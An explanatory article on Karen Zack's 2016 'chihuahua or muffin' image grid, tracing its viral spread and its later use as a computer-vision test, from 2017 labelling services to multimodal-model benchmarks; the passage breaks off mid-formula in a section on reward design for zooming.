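# "Chihuahua or muffin": the 2016 image grid and its use as a test and symbol of computer vision

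## Where the grid came from and why the two things look alike (2015 to 2016)

"Chihuahua or muffin" is a picture that Karen Zack, who worked in media production, posted on Twitter in March 2016. It is a four-by-four grid of small photographs, eight of chihuahuas' faces and eight of blueberry muffins, all so close up and so alike in colour that a person has to look twice to tell them apart. Zack meant it as a joke for people. Mariya Yao noted that speakers in the AI industry then began showing it in their presentations. Researchers later turned it into tests of computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with pictures.

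The dogs and muffins alternate like the squares of a chessboard. *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024), a comparison of AI models, describes one copy of the grid picture by picture. The top row runs muffin, dog, muffin, dog, the second row starts with a dog, and the rows below continue the pattern. One picture in the bottom row has two chihuahuas, so the eight dog pictures show nine dogs. A person put the grid together without any help from a machine beyond an ordinary image search.

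### The series and how it spread

The grid came fairly late in a series. Zack told the television station KPTV, in a report FOX61 carried, that she had saved a batch of duckling photographs because she found them adorable, and noticed while looking through the album that they resembled plantains frying in a pan. After that, she searched Google for animals and for food and put pictures together when she spotted a resemblance. In VICE's *Unwind with Some Pictures of Puppies that Look Like Fried Chicken*, she added that she noticed the patterns when she zoomed out "to look at the collections altogether".

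NPR (2016), Boston 25 News and Willamette Week embedded the posts in their articles, and the embedded copies carry these dates:

| Date on the post | Zack's question |
|---|---|
| 20 November 2015 | duckling or plantain |
| 10 December 2015 | shrew or kiwi |
| 3 March 2016 | labradoodle or fried chicken |
| 8 March 2016 | puppy or bagel |
| 9 March 2016 | sheepdog or mop |
| 10 March 2016 | chihuahua or muffin |
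| 12 March 2016 | shiba or marshmallow |
| 13 March 2016 | parrot or guacamole |

Sources differ by a day on when Zack posted the muffin grid. FOX61 and Thompson's *'Dog or Bread?' Question Takes Over Twitter*, a Voice of America piece for English learners, both say she posted it on a Wednesday, which was 9 March. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (Helm and Gurevych, 2026) also gives 9 March. Sources differ by a day on the bagel post too, with MTV's *'Dog Or Fried Chicken?' Is The Most Disgustdorable Meme You'll Ever See* dating it to 7 March. Time zones probably explain both differences. Zack was on the US Pacific coast, eight hours behind universal time in early March, so anything she posted after four in the afternoon fell on the next day in universal time.

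The series drew little press until the labradoodle post, which Zack told NPR got things going. MTV counted 11,000 retweets for the labradoodle and bagel posts. The muffin grid then passed both, with more than 22,000 shares in its first 24 hours by FOX61's count and more than 24,000 retweets by Thompson's. NPR ran its story on 11 March, and BuzzFeed, New York magazine and The Huffington Post covered the series around the same time. The reporters treated it as a visual joke about pets and snacks. The A.V. Club's *See how these adorable puppies resemble delicious food items* compared it with the striped dress whose colours people had argued over online, and did not mention computers.

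Other people made their own versions almost immediately. Boston 25 News reproduced a "pomeranian or pancake?" dated 10 March, and NPR listed versions pairing dalmatians with chocolate chip ice cream, a pug with a loaf, and a shar-pei with a croissant. Tasting Table's *An Animal-And-Food Photo Meme Is Taking Over The Internet* chose "Sloth or pain au chocolat", from 14 March, as its favourite.

It is less clear whether the idea was entirely Zack's. Boston 25 News reported that a widely circulated Tumblr post had already compared labradoodles with fried chicken and may have inspired her. The station gave no date for the post and no evidence that Zack had seen it. Even if she had, the post would explain only the labradoodle pair, because the ducklings and the shrews came months earlier. Zack herself told KPTV that people had been comparing animals with food for a while, and that she was shocked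 when her versions went viral.

The first link to AI was also a joke. Within days, someone gathered the pictures on the image-sharing site Imgur under the title "Deep Learning Training Set", according to Business Insider's *The Internet is going nuts over these pictures*. Deep learning is the method behind most modern image recognition, and a training set is the collection of examples a program learns from. By the end of the month, a blogger had also run the pictures through a recognition program for the post *On Labradoodles and Fried Chicken*.

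### Why a chihuahua looks like a muffin

The resemblance comes mostly from three dark spots. Seen from the front, a chihuahua's large, round, dark eyes and small dark nose form a triangle on a pale face. Blueberries that break through the top of a muffin are also dark and round, and about the same size relative to the whole. Helm and Gurevych, who built a test from the same resemblance, also attribute it to the snout and eyes, which look very similar to berries from a distance.

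The short tan fur and baked crumb around the spots are also nearly the same colour, and both shade from light to brown across a curved surface. A chihuahua's skull and a muffin's top are both domed, which gives both pictures a rounded outline.

The grid's tight crops also make the two look more alike. In an ordinary photograph, a chihuahua's large upright ears are enough to identify it, as are its legs or collar, and a muffin usually comes with a paper cup and a plate. The crops remove most of these clues and leave the one part of each object that resembles the other.

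The remaining differences are mostly in fine detail. FOX61 described the grid as a collage of muffins at first glance, with snouts and whiskers visible on a closer look. Blurring removes these details first and leaves the coarse pattern of dark spots on a tan disc. Two journalists noticed this by accident. George, in *The Internet Is Obsessed With "Puppies Or Bagels"*, couldn't tell the puppies from the bagels while squinting, and Tasting Table's writer couldn't tell the pictures apart without contact lenses. Shrinking a picture has much the same effect as blurring it, which is why the joke works better as a grid on a phone than as sixteen full-sized photographs.

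The arrangement of features also helps to tell the two apart. A dog's eyes are level with each other, with the nose below and between them, whereas the berries in a muffin vary in number and position. Togootogtokh and Amartuvshin (2018) suggest in *Deep Learning Approach for Very Similar Objects Recognition* that people recognise a dog's head by a stored pattern of two symmetrical eyes with a nose some distance away. This may explain why a person who studies one cell at a time soon identifies it correctly, but they offer the idea as motivation for their program and did no experiment on people.

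The other pairs in the series look alike because of different features, and no single weakness of human vision explains them all. Labradoodles look like fried chicken because of the texture of their curls, and the puppies look like bagels because they sleep curled into a ring.

### Pictures chosen to confuse people

Zack looked through search results and kept only the photographs that resembled each other. Most photographs of chihuahuas look nothing like muffins. Togootogtokh and Amartuvshin counted 1,750 pictures of chihuahuas and 1,335 of muffins in the full ImageNet collection, a very large set of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test vision programs. Nobody had picked those for their likeness, so a program could do very well on them and badly on Zack's sixteen. The share of cells that a program gets wrong is therefore not a good estimate of how often it would mistake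 a dog for food in ordinary photographs. Because the grid has only sixteen cells, each one changes the result by 6.25 percentage points.

Zack chose the pictures by what fooled her own eye. She did not test them on any program, and she did not alter them to create adversarial examples, which are inputs changed on purpose, often invisibly to people, so that a model gets them wrong. Pictures that are hard for people are not necessarily hard for a machine, or vice versa, because a machine may rely on texture or some other cue that people overlook. How hard the grid was for computers was therefore an open question in 2016.

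### What an image classifier does

The first programs people tried on the grid were image classifiers, which take in a picture and return one or more labels for what it shows. The program receives the picture as a table of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. The network that Togootogtokh and Amartuvshin adapted normally takes a square of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. It passes these through a series of layers. The early layers respond to simple features such as edges and blobs of colour, and the later ones to combinations typical of particular objects.

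A classifier of this kind can only choose labels from a list that people fixed beforehand, which sometimes explains an answer that looks foolish. The version of ImageNet that most classifiers learn from has 1,000 categories, and none of them is cake. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a study of the mistakes that classifiers still made on ImageNet, therefore counts a cake as "bakery", and applies the same rule to any other baked item without its own category, which includes muffins. A classifier with this list can answer "chihuahua" but not "muffin", however well it tells the two apart. A shorter list limits the answers even more. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for the Dog vs. Food (a.k.a. Dog Food) Dataset* describes a collection inspired by the same look-alikes, with every picture labeled dog, chicken or muffin. A program limited to those labels would have to give one of them to a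 picture of a bicycle.

With each label comes a confidence score, usually a number from 0 to 1. In a typical network the last layer produces one raw score $z_i$ for each label, and a formula called softmax converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose there are two labels, and the raw scores are 4 for "chihuahua" and 0 for "muffin". The confidence in "chihuahua" is then $e^4/(e^4+1)$, or about 0.98. Because the confidences must add up to 1, they measure how far one label is ahead of the others on the list, not whether any of them fits.

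A confidence score also differs from accuracy, which is the share of correct answers over many pictures. A classifier can be wrong about a picture and still give its answer a score of 0.98. Ideally, answers with that score would be right 98 times in 100, but ordinary training does not guarantee it. People easily confuse the two measures, and Togootogtokh and Amartuvshin print the scores for individual dogs and muffins under the heading "Accuracy".

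The network learns to produce its raw scores through training. People first collect pictures and label each one correctly. The network, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights, predicts labels for a small batch of these pictures. A second formula, the loss, then turns the predictions into a penalty. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score that the network gave to the correct label. If that score was 0.98, the penalty is about 0.02, and if it was 0.02, the penalty is about 3.9, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. The training program works out how each weight contributed to the penalty, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, then repeats this with the next batch. After many passes through the collection, the developers measure accuracy on pictures kept out of training.

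No one programs the network to look for ears or paper cups. It learns to rely on whatever patterns in the pixels separated the labels in its training pictures. Those may include the shape of a muzzle, or a white plate if most of the muffins in the collection sat on one.

This way of learning is one source of brittleness, the tendency of a system that usually succeeds to fail after a change that people would find trivial. People also hesitate over Zack's grid, so a program's mistakes on it are not enough to show brittleness. Multimodal models, which are language models that also take pictures as input, provide a clearer case. Fan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Muffin or Chihuahua?*, collected photographs that every model in their test could interpret correctly one at a time, then pasted several onto a single canvas. People answered 96% of the questions about these composites correctly. GPT-4o,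 the best model tested, answered 75.5% correctly, though some of its errors were on questions about where a photograph was on the canvas, which don't arise with a single picture.

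## Early tests with labelling services and trained classifiers (2017 to 2023)

On 22 September 2017, eighteen months after Zack posted the grid, Mariya Yao tried it on six commercial online services that returned labels for what an uploaded picture showed. According to Yao's article for TOPBOTS, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Google and Clarifai labelled pictures entirely by machine and charged a tenth to a fifth of a cent for each. Cloudsight combined a program with human workers, charged two cents per picture and took about 14 seconds, while the others averaged two seconds or less.

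Yao cut the grid into its 16 photographs and sent each one to all six services, using an open-source program by the engineer Gaurav Oberoi that collects the answers in one place. The services therefore did not have to find a cell within a larger picture, a difficulty that Helm and Gurevych included in their 2026 test. Most services returned a list of labels with confidence scores. Microsoft added a one-line caption, and Cloudsight returned only a caption.

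### A recount from the raw log

TOPBOTS (2017) put a log of the full answers online. A recount of the log gives the following results for the eight chihuahua pictures and eight muffin pictures. An answer counts as "chihuahua" or "muffin" if the word appears anywhere in it, and "bran muffin" counts as a muffin. For Microsoft, the dog and food columns are based on the captions.

| Service | "Dog" for a dog (of 8) | "Chihuahua" for a dog (of 8) | Food for a muffin (of 8) | "Muffin" for a muffin (of 8) | Other answers for muffins |
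|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | none |
| Google | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 | "snout" |
| IBM | 8 | 6 | 7 | 4 | a tie between fruit and fruit fly |
| Clarifai | 8 | 0 | 7 | 5 | "dog" |
| Cloudsight | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0 | skipped two |
| Microsoft | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | "stuffed animal" twice, "teddy bear", "animal" |

All six services recognised all eight dogs as dogs. For the muffins, 39 of the 48 answers were food, six were an animal, a toy or part of an animal, two were blank, and one was undecided. Tight cropping may explain why the services made mistakes only on the muffins, since it removes a muffin's paper cup and plate but keeps a dog's eyes and nose. Eight muffins are too few to confirm this.

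The mistakes were also concentrated in a few pictures. Three of the muffins caused no problems for any service. On the last muffin in the log, Clarifai returned "dog" with a score of 0.99 and Microsoft captioned it "a close up of an animal", while Google put "muffin" first but also listed "snout". On the second muffin, Google's only labels were "snout" (0.62) and "dog breed group" (0.58), and IBM gave fruit and fruit fly 0.50 each. Cloudsight rejected that picture as blurry, which fits the observation that blurring makes the grid harder for people too.

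Microsoft's captions contain four confusions, but its separate lists of labels contain only one clear one. For the two muffins it captioned as stuffed animals, the labels included "bread", and for one of them also "food", at 0.87. The "teddy bear" muffin got no labels. Only the last muffin had both a wrong caption and wrong labels, with "animal" at 0.94.

These numbers differ slightly from the published ones. Yao wrote that Google ranked "muffin" first for six of seven muffins, but the log shows seven of eight. This is probably a counting error, and it hardly changes the share. She also reported three wrong captions from Microsoft, which described muffins as stuffed animals or a teddy bear. That count is correct for toys but omits the caption that described a muffin as an animal.

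### Why the first label is a poor measure

Yao praised Google as the best at identifying muffins because it was the only service to list "muffin" first. Amazon never listed it first but included it for all eight muffins, and for six of them "Muffin" had the same score as the top label. A typical answer was Bread, Dessert, Food and Muffin, all at 0.93. "Muffin" came fourth because the tied labels are in alphabetical order.

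The ties probably come from how Amazon organised its labels. A muffin is also a dessert and a food, and the service seems to have scored each broader label at least as high as the narrower one. That fits its scores for one muffin, which were 0.89 for Cookie and Food and 0.55 for Bread, Dessert and Muffin. Peterson compared several services on a photograph with a horse in it and found the same pattern in Amazon's results, where Animal, Horse and Mammal all scored 98%.

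IBM's first label for every muffin was "light brown color", and Clarifai's was "sweet" for seven of the eight. Both are reasonable descriptions, but they count as failures to recognise a muffin if only the first label is scored.

ImageNet (2012) had already dealt with a version of this problem in its 2012 recognition contest. A program could give up to five labels per picture, and the judges scored the best match so that they wouldn't penalise it for naming something that was in the picture but missing from the official answer. Counting only the first label, Google scored seven out of eight on Yao's muffins and Amazon scored zero. Under the ImageNet rule, Google would still have scored seven, but Amazon would have scored eight.

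### Did a toddler beat deep learning?

Yao concluded that "a human toddler beats deep learning" at telling food from dogs, but she tested no toddlers. Amazon's service sorted all 16 pictures correctly into dogs and food, so a toddler could at best have tied with it. Her results support only the weaker claim that some of the other services made mistakes a small child might not have made. The article was meant to entertain, and Yao called this kind of research "highly unscientific".

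Later research on children supports a narrower version of her claim. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann note in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2023) that adults and neural networks both score close to the maximum on undistorted photographs. When the photographs are distorted, adults still cope well, but networks trained on the standard ImageNet pictures do much worse. In the study's 2022 preprint, they reported that young children already handled distortion essentially as well as adults. So in 2017, a child was probably better than an ordinary network at recognising distorted pictures. By 2023, according to Huber and colleagues, networks trained on far larger collections had reached human-level robustness.

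### Ordinary photographs and dog-shaped cupcakes

Yao knew the grid's pictures were unusually confusing, so she also tried the services on ordinary photographs from ImageNet. Her article for TOPBOTS describes examples but gives no overall score. The services easily identified a chihuahua with bulging eyes and pointed ears, but had more trouble with costumes and pictures with several subjects. For a photograph of a person and a dog, both in hats, IBM's service labelled the hats but not the person or the dog.

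One picture in ImageNet's muffin category showed a cupcake decorated as the Cookie Monster. Several services labelled it "cake", "cupcake" or "cookie", which Yao thought were better labels than the official one. She suggested looking for mistakes in a collection by running many of its pictures through several services and checking those where the results differed from the official label.

She then tried to trick the services. For a photograph of a chihuahua and a muffin together, only IBM and Cloudsight reported any food, and IBM suggested takoyaki, gyoza and cannoli. For cupcakes shaped like dogs, Microsoft returned the caption "a bunch of stuffed animals", Google scored "dog like mammal" at 0.89 and "cake" at 0.79, and Clarifai scored "food" at 0.99 and "mammal" at 0.96. Cloudsight returned "12-piece West Highland White Terrier cupcakes", which shows how much its human workers helped.

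It's hard to say which of the cupcake answers are mistakes, because the object is a cake that depicts a dog. A list with both labels describes it better than either label alone, though a reader couldn't learn from the list that the dog is made of icing.

### What the list of labels allows

A service's score on Yao's test also depends on how specific its labels have to be. If "dog" is enough for a chihuahua and any kind of food is enough for a muffin, Clarifai gets 15 of 16 right. If the label must contain "chihuahua" or "muffin", Clarifai gets 5 and Microsoft gets none. Amazon gets all 16 either way.

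People also find fine distinctions difficult. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) compared human answers with those of a standard network. It found that people often chose several labels for a picture even when they thought it contained one object, and did especially badly at telling closely related categories apart.

The full ImageNet collection, which supplied Yao's ordinary photographs, contains about 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories, according to ImageNet. The categories are very specific, and one of them is "muffin man", a travelling seller of muffins.

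The 1,000-category version of ImageNet that most classifiers learned from has 1,281,167 training pictures, according to Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k*. ImageNet's official list of these categories includes more than a hundred dog breeds and baked goods such as bagel, pretzel and French loaf, but no muffin or cookie. A classifier with this list might call a muffin "dough", "bagel", "teddy bear" or one of the dog breeds.

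Some of Zack's other pairs would have made a fairer test for such a classifier, because its list of categories includes both the Old English sheepdog and the mop, and both guacamole and several parrots. For chihuahuas and muffins, someone first had to give the network a new list and train it to recognise the missing category.

### Training a network for the pair

Togootogtokh and Amartuvshin did this in 2018 with transfer learning, reusing a network designed for a large set of pictures on a new task with few examples. Transfer learning works because the simple features in a network's early layers are useful for almost any picture, so a developer can keep those layers and train only the last part on the new labels. That takes far fewer pictures than training a whole network from scratch, because there are fewer weights to adjust.

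Togootogtokh and Amartuvshin started from VGG19, a network design from 2014. Most of its layers are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the picture and record where each filter's pattern occurs. These layers come in five blocks, which reduce the picture to a 7 by 7 grid with 512 measurements at each position. In the original design, three further layers turn these measurements into scores for ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

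The authors replaced those last three layers with a small new network that ends in a softmax with two outputs, chihuahua and muffin. They wrote that they trained only the new part and left the weights of the five blocks unchanged.

They trained the network on 500 pictures of each kind, which they flipped, rotated and cropped at random to add variety. They divided every pixel value by 255 to bring it between 0 and 1. The training ran in two stages of 25 passes each, which they called pretraining and fine-tuning. They reported an accuracy "close to 98%" and concluded that their method had "fully solved" the recognition of very similar objects.

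The paper gives weak evidence for its result of about 98%, though such a result is believable for two categories as different as dogs and baked goods. It doesn't make clear which pictures were used for testing. The authors collected 1,000 pictures, and training on 500 of each kind uses all of them. The printed procedure calls for 300 more to check the result, but the paper doesn't explain where those came from. If they overlapped with the training pictures, the 98% partly measures how well the classifier memorized pictures it had already seen.

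The printed procedure makes this worse. Its first line, read literally, puts flipped copies of test pictures into the training set and rotated copies of training pictures into the test set. This may just be careless notation, but if the program did the same, the network was tested on versions of pictures it had been trained on.

It is also unclear whether the network reused anything from ImageNet. According to the text, it did, but both printed procedures create the network with the setting "weights=none", which means random starting values. The second stage then loads the weights saved from the first. If the procedures are correct as printed, the network learned only from the authors' own 1,000 pictures, and the method was not transfer learning from ImageNet.

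One of the results tables gives an "accuracy" between 0.97 and 0.99 for each of nine very similar pictures, but these figures are confidence scores. Nine high scores on pictures that the authors picked don't show how often the network fails. The "error" column beside them is also confusing, because several pictures have an accuracy of 0.98 and an error of 0.12, which add up to more than 1.

A second table compares the network's results on six pictures with those of five services that Yao tested. Of the services' 30 scores, 27 are identical to scores in her log. The authors may have copied her results or run the same program on the same pictures. The paper credits Oberoi's program but does not mention Yao.

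Either way, the comparison doesn't support their claim that ordinary deep learning had failed at the problem. All 30 answers from the services are right about whether the picture shows a dog or food. The new network looks better only because its labels are more specific and some of its scores are higher. A network with two labels also gets high scores more easily, because its confidence isn't split among labels such as bread, cake and scone.

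The paper also claimed that its method would work for all problems of this type. It included a picture of labradoodles and fried chicken as another example, but reported no results for it.

### The 2023 dataset

Other people put together larger collections of the look-alikes for training classifiers. One hosted by Hugging Face has 3,000 pictures, 1,000 of dogs and 2,000 of fried chicken and muffins. The pictures came from the internet, and their original labels came from the search terms used to find them. The hosted version puts chicken and muffins under one label, "food", so a classifier trained on it doesn't need to distinguish the two.

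In 2023, Samuel Cortinhas published a collection of about 6,000 chihuahua and muffin pictures from Google Images on the data-science site Kaggle and placed it in the public domain. *Anomaly Detection by Context Contrasting* (Ryser, Sutter and colleagues, 2024) used the collection to test a method for spotting unusual pictures. The intended use was medical screening, where a program may train on thousands of healthy scans but hardly any examples of a rare disease.

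They trained a network on only one kind of picture, such as muffins, and then tested whether it could pick out the chihuahuas in a mixed set. During training, the network also saw an altered copy of each picture, for example upside down or with its colours inverted. It learned to keep originals and altered copies in two separate groups, with each picture in a matching position in both. The program then compared each new picture with the most similar training picture and treated a poor match as a sign of something unusual.

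Ryser and colleagues measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen odd picture gets a higher "unusual" score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Averaged over tests with chihuahuas as the normal pictures and tests with muffins as the normal pictures, the upside-down version of their method reached 94.9%, close to the 95.2% of the best earlier method trained in the same way. A method built on CLIP, a model already trained on a huge number of other pictures, reached 98.6%.

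Ryser and colleagues also tested the methods on a separate collection of 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs of all kinds, where most of them scored lower than on Cortinhas's pictures. The upside-down version reached 90.9%, and the best earlier method 90.3%. The CLIP-based method scored slightly higher, at 99.7%. Most of the methods may have done better on Cortinhas's pictures because those came from an ordinary image search rather than from Zack's hand-picked look-alikes.

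## Tests with multimodal models: the shuffled grid and larger grids (2023 to 2026)

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, and people soon tried it on Zack's grid. It labelled the cells correctly, which amazed many of them, according to the Chinese technology outlet Quantum Bit. In November, Xin Eric Wang, an assistant professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, gave GPT-4 the same pictures in a different order and layout. It miscounted the pictures and mislabelled chihuahuas it had identified correctly in the original grid.

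Wang suspected contamination, which occurs when a test or its answers are in a model's training data. He suggested that the grid was so popular online that the answer appeared many times in GPT-4's training data, and that the model had memorised it. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who then led AI research at Meta, responded with a warning against testing on the training set. Outsiders couldn't check whether the grid was included, because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data.

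A rival explanation is that such a model has difficulty with many cells at once, whether or not the picture was in its training data. A multimodal model typically has a vision encoder, which turns small patches of the picture into lists of numbers, and a projection layer, which converts those lists into a form that a language model can use. The language model then generates the answer a piece at a time. It isn't limited to a fixed list of labels, so it can answer "muffin" where many of the classifiers in Yao's 2017 test could not. But it also has to match patches to cells, which the services Yao tested did not have to do because she sent them one crop at a time.

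### Weighing the follow-up trials

Quantum Bit collected variations that other people tried. One person cut the grid to three by three, in case the layout had been too complicated, but GPT-4 still made many errors. Another sent some of the pictures separately, and GPT-4 got five out of five right.

The five correct answers suggest that GPT-4 could tell a chihuahua from a muffin when it saw one at a time. But five is a small sample, since a model that is right 80% of the time gets five in a row about a third of the time. The errors on the three-by-three grid fit both explanations, because that grid was a new arrangement and still had nine cells. Wang thought that putting the confusing pictures together was the whole point of the challenge.

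Someone also got a correct answer by telling GPT-4 to take a deep breath and think step by step. If this was on a rearranged grid, as the account implies, GPT-4 had some ability to read the cells and wasn't only reciting. In the same answer it described the picture as a visual pun or famous meme. Quantum Bit took this as a sign that the original was in the training data, which it probably was. But recognising a meme is different from knowing what is in each cell, and Zack's post didn't include the answers.

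Because dogs and muffins alternate in the original grid, a model could also get all sixteen cells right by recognising the first few and continuing the pattern. Most rearrangements would break the pattern.

Gemini Pro, a Google model, seems to have taken a shortcut of this kind. For *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond*, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory had GPT-4 and Gemini label every cell of the muffin grid and of a similar grid of dogs and fried chicken. In the chicken grid, Gemini labeled the first row correctly and then repeated it three times, although the pattern is reversed in the bottom two rows. In the muffin grid, it labeled the first two rows correctly and then repeated the second row twice, which made the whole third row wrong and the fourth right. The researchers reported that Gemini identified half of the objects correctly, which is true of the chicken grid, but it got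 12 of 16 right in the muffin grid.

GPT-4 labelled all 32 cells correctly. It can't have done so just by alternating labels, because the rows of the chicken grid don't alternate regularly, and it also identified the one cell in the muffin grid with two dogs. It may have memorized the answers, since the researchers used the familiar arrangement. The result conflicts with a trial in Quantum Bit's account, in which GPT-4 could not reliably tell the dogs from the chicken. Nobody reported repeating these trials, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

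### Why one perfect grid proves little

Suppose a model labels each cell correctly with probability 0.95, and its errors on different cells are independent. The chance that it gets the whole grid right is

$$0.95^{16} \approx 0.44$$

A model that labels single cells very accurately can still mislabel at least one cell on more than half of grids. With 99% accuracy per cell, it would do so on about 15% of grids.

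A model with a 0.95 probability of labelling each picture correctly would label the original grid perfectly and then make at least one mistake on the shuffled one about 25% of the time (0.44 × 0.56), even if it had memorised nothing and the two grids were equally hard. Wang's result is stronger evidence of memorisation if GPT-4 made several mistakes, but Quantum Bit did not report how many it made. It did report that GPT-4 got the number of pictures wrong, which is a different error from mistaking a dog for a muffin.

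It is also doubtful that errors are independent. A model that skips a cell may shift every later label by one place, which makes most of those labels wrong in an alternating grid. When errors cluster like this, a model labels more grids perfectly than it would with independent errors at the same average accuracy, but it makes many mistakes on the others.

A better test of memorisation would compare the original grid with many new arrangements, some alternating and some irregular, and run each several times. It would also include look-alike grids that had never been online. A large drop in accuracy from the famous grid to a new one with the same pattern would then be hard to explain except by memorisation.

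### Evidence that crowding is enough

Researchers had already found a similar weakness with pictures less famous than Zack's. In October 2023, Cui, Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4V on images that each combined several similar pictures, and on single pictures taken from those images (*Holistic Analysis of Hallucination in GPT-4V(ision)*). It was right on 92.6% of the single pictures and 14.8% of the combined images.

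The usual difference is smaller than in those figures. Cui and colleagues built their collection largely from cases in which GPT-4 had failed, and this comparison used only 56 pictures. They also found that asking the model to think step by step usually didn't help, so that prompt's success on the muffins may have been luck.

Wang and his colleagues then designed a more careful test, MultipanelVQA, and thanked the people whose Twitter discussion of the muffins had helped shape it. Fan and colleagues presented it at a computational linguistics conference in August 2024. Of its 6,600 questions, 300 are about real posters and web page screenshots, and the other 6,300 are about composites that a script assembled from two to eight photographs. The photographs come from two general collections, so most have nothing to do with dogs or muffins.

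Fan and colleagues built the composites only from photographs that the models could interpret one at a time. If a model fails on a composite, the cause must therefore be something about the combination, such as the neighbouring pictures, the smaller size or the need to find the right position.

GPT-4o did about as well on the posters and screenshots (78.2%) as on the composites (75.5%), while people scored 99.0% and 96.0%. Fan and colleagues did not filter the posters and screenshots as they did the composites, so errors there could also come from content that a model would misread even in isolation.

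The average hides large differences between the three kinds of question:

| Question about a composite | Guessing | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do any or all of the pictures show a certain thing? | 47.2% | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| What is in the picture at a given position? | 43.5% | 83.0% | 97.1% |
| At which position is the picture that fits a description? | 24.4% | 49.0% | 94.0% |

GPT-4o was almost as good as people at judging whether something appeared in the pictures. Nearly three quarters of its overall shortfall came from the last kind of question, where it had to choose the correct position. So it often recognised what was there but couldn't say where it was. A cell-by-cell answer to the muffin grid requires both abilities.

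Fan and colleagues also separated the effect of neighbouring pictures from the effect of size. They took questions about one picture in a composite and erased the other pictures, leaving the target as small as before. Every model improved. When they then showed the target at full size, every model answered correctly, but for most models this second gain was smaller than the first, so the neighbouring pictures had done more harm than the loss of detail.

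The better models also did worse when the pictures in a composite were similar. When Fan and colleagues made the pictures less alike, GPT-4o's score rose from 74.8% to 78.3%, and that of Google's Gemini Pro Vision from 74.2% to 81.3%. All the models did worse as the number of pictures grew. A grid of sixteen look-alikes presents both difficulties, and has twice as many pictures as the largest composite in the benchmark.

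These results show that a model can fail on a new composite even when it hasn't memorised another version of it, so crowding could explain GPT-4's mistakes on the shuffled grid. They can't show whether memory explains its success on the original, because the benchmark has no famous composite to compare with a shuffled copy. Fan and colleagues argue that their method keeps the test pictures out of the training data, but this applies only to the finished composites. A model might have seen the individual photographs, which came from public collections.

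### The Muffin and Chihuahua dataset

In September 2026, Helm and Gurevych turned the grid into a larger test with 3,600 pictures. They started with the sixteen crops that Yao had put online in 2017, each 186 pixels wide. A program rotated each crop by a random angle, sometimes flipped or blurred it, changed its brightness or contrast, and placed the results in grids from 1 by 1 to 16 by 16. It also printed a number in the corner of every cell. The pictures are 1,024 to 8,192 pixels on each side.

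In the first of two tasks, the model receives a cell number and has to say whether that cell shows a muffin or a chihuahua, so guessing is right 50% of the time. In the second, every cell except one shows a chihuahua, and the model has to give the number of the cell with the muffin. This task starts with a 2 by 2 grid because a single picture can't have an odd one out. Guessing is right 25% of the time at that size, but only 0.4% of the time on a 16 by 16 grid.

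Helm and Gurevych tested Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, a small open model with about seven billion weights, and versions of it with further training. Some could zoom in by giving the coordinates of a rectangle to a program, which returned an enlarged crop for the model to process before answering. The last column below gives results for a version that received a small bonus in training whenever it zoomed in and then answered correctly.

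| Task | Grid | Original model | After training, no zoom | After training, with zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name one cell | 1 × 1 | 89.5% | 72.75% | 74.25% |
| Name one cell | 2 × 2 | 86.5% | 91.5% | 95.5% |
| Name one cell | 4 × 4 | 83.5% | 91.75% | 94.75% |
| Name one cell | 8 × 8 | 69.25% | 81.75% | 82.25% |
| Name one cell | 16 × 16 | 57.75% | 63.75% | 77.5% |
| Find the muffin | 2 × 2 | 90.25% | 93.5% | 96.25% |
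| Find the muffin | 4 × 4 | 76.0% | 91.75% | 94.75% |
| Find the muffin | 8 × 8 | 56.75% | 66.75% | 72.5% |
| Find the muffin | 16 × 16 | 1.75% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

On a sixteen-cell grid, the same size as Zack's, the original model labeled 83.5% of cells correctly. If its errors were independent, it would label all sixteen correctly only about 6% of the time.

The 8 by 8 results suggest that much of the difficulty is in finding the right cell. The original model correctly identified what was in a given cell 69.25% of the time, not far above guessing. If it misjudged cells that often when looking for the muffin, it would get about 20 of the 64 wrong and could not pick out the right one. Yet it found the muffin 56.75% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing. It was apparently better at noticing an odd cell and reading its number than at locating a cell from its number.

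Loss of detail probably adds to the problem on the largest grids. Before testing, Helm and Gurevych shrank pictures larger than 3.92 million pixels, or about 1,980 pixels on each side. A cell in a 16 by 16 grid was at most about 124 pixels wide, and only 64 pixels wide in the smallest pictures. Qwen 2.5 VL uses roughly one unit of input for every 28 by 28 pixels, or between 5 and 20 per cell. Helm and Gurevych didn't erase the neighbouring cells as Fan and colleagues had done, so the effects of crowding and shrinking can't be separated in their scores.

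Yao's crops may well have been in the models' training data, since they had been online for years, but the models can't have memorised the answers to grids that a program had just assembled. Because all 3,600 pictures use the same sixteen crops, the dataset is a poor test of telling dogs from muffins in general, though it is a good test of finding things in a crowded picture.

### Training a model to zoom in

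The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to a question and a program adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring answers more likely. None of the training questions came from the muffin grids. The first round used 6,698 questions, many of them about infographics, and a second round used harder questions about small details.

Rewarding correct answers alone tends to make a model give up zooming, because at first it zooms badly and gets worse results than without the tool. Helm and Gurevych therefore designed an extra reward for useful zooms. After a correct answer, their program replaces the crop that the model chose with a decoy from elsewhere in the picture. It then calculates how probable the model's final explanation is with the real crop, $P$, and with the decoy, $P'$. In its basic form the reward is

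$$r = \log\frac{2P}{P+P'}$$

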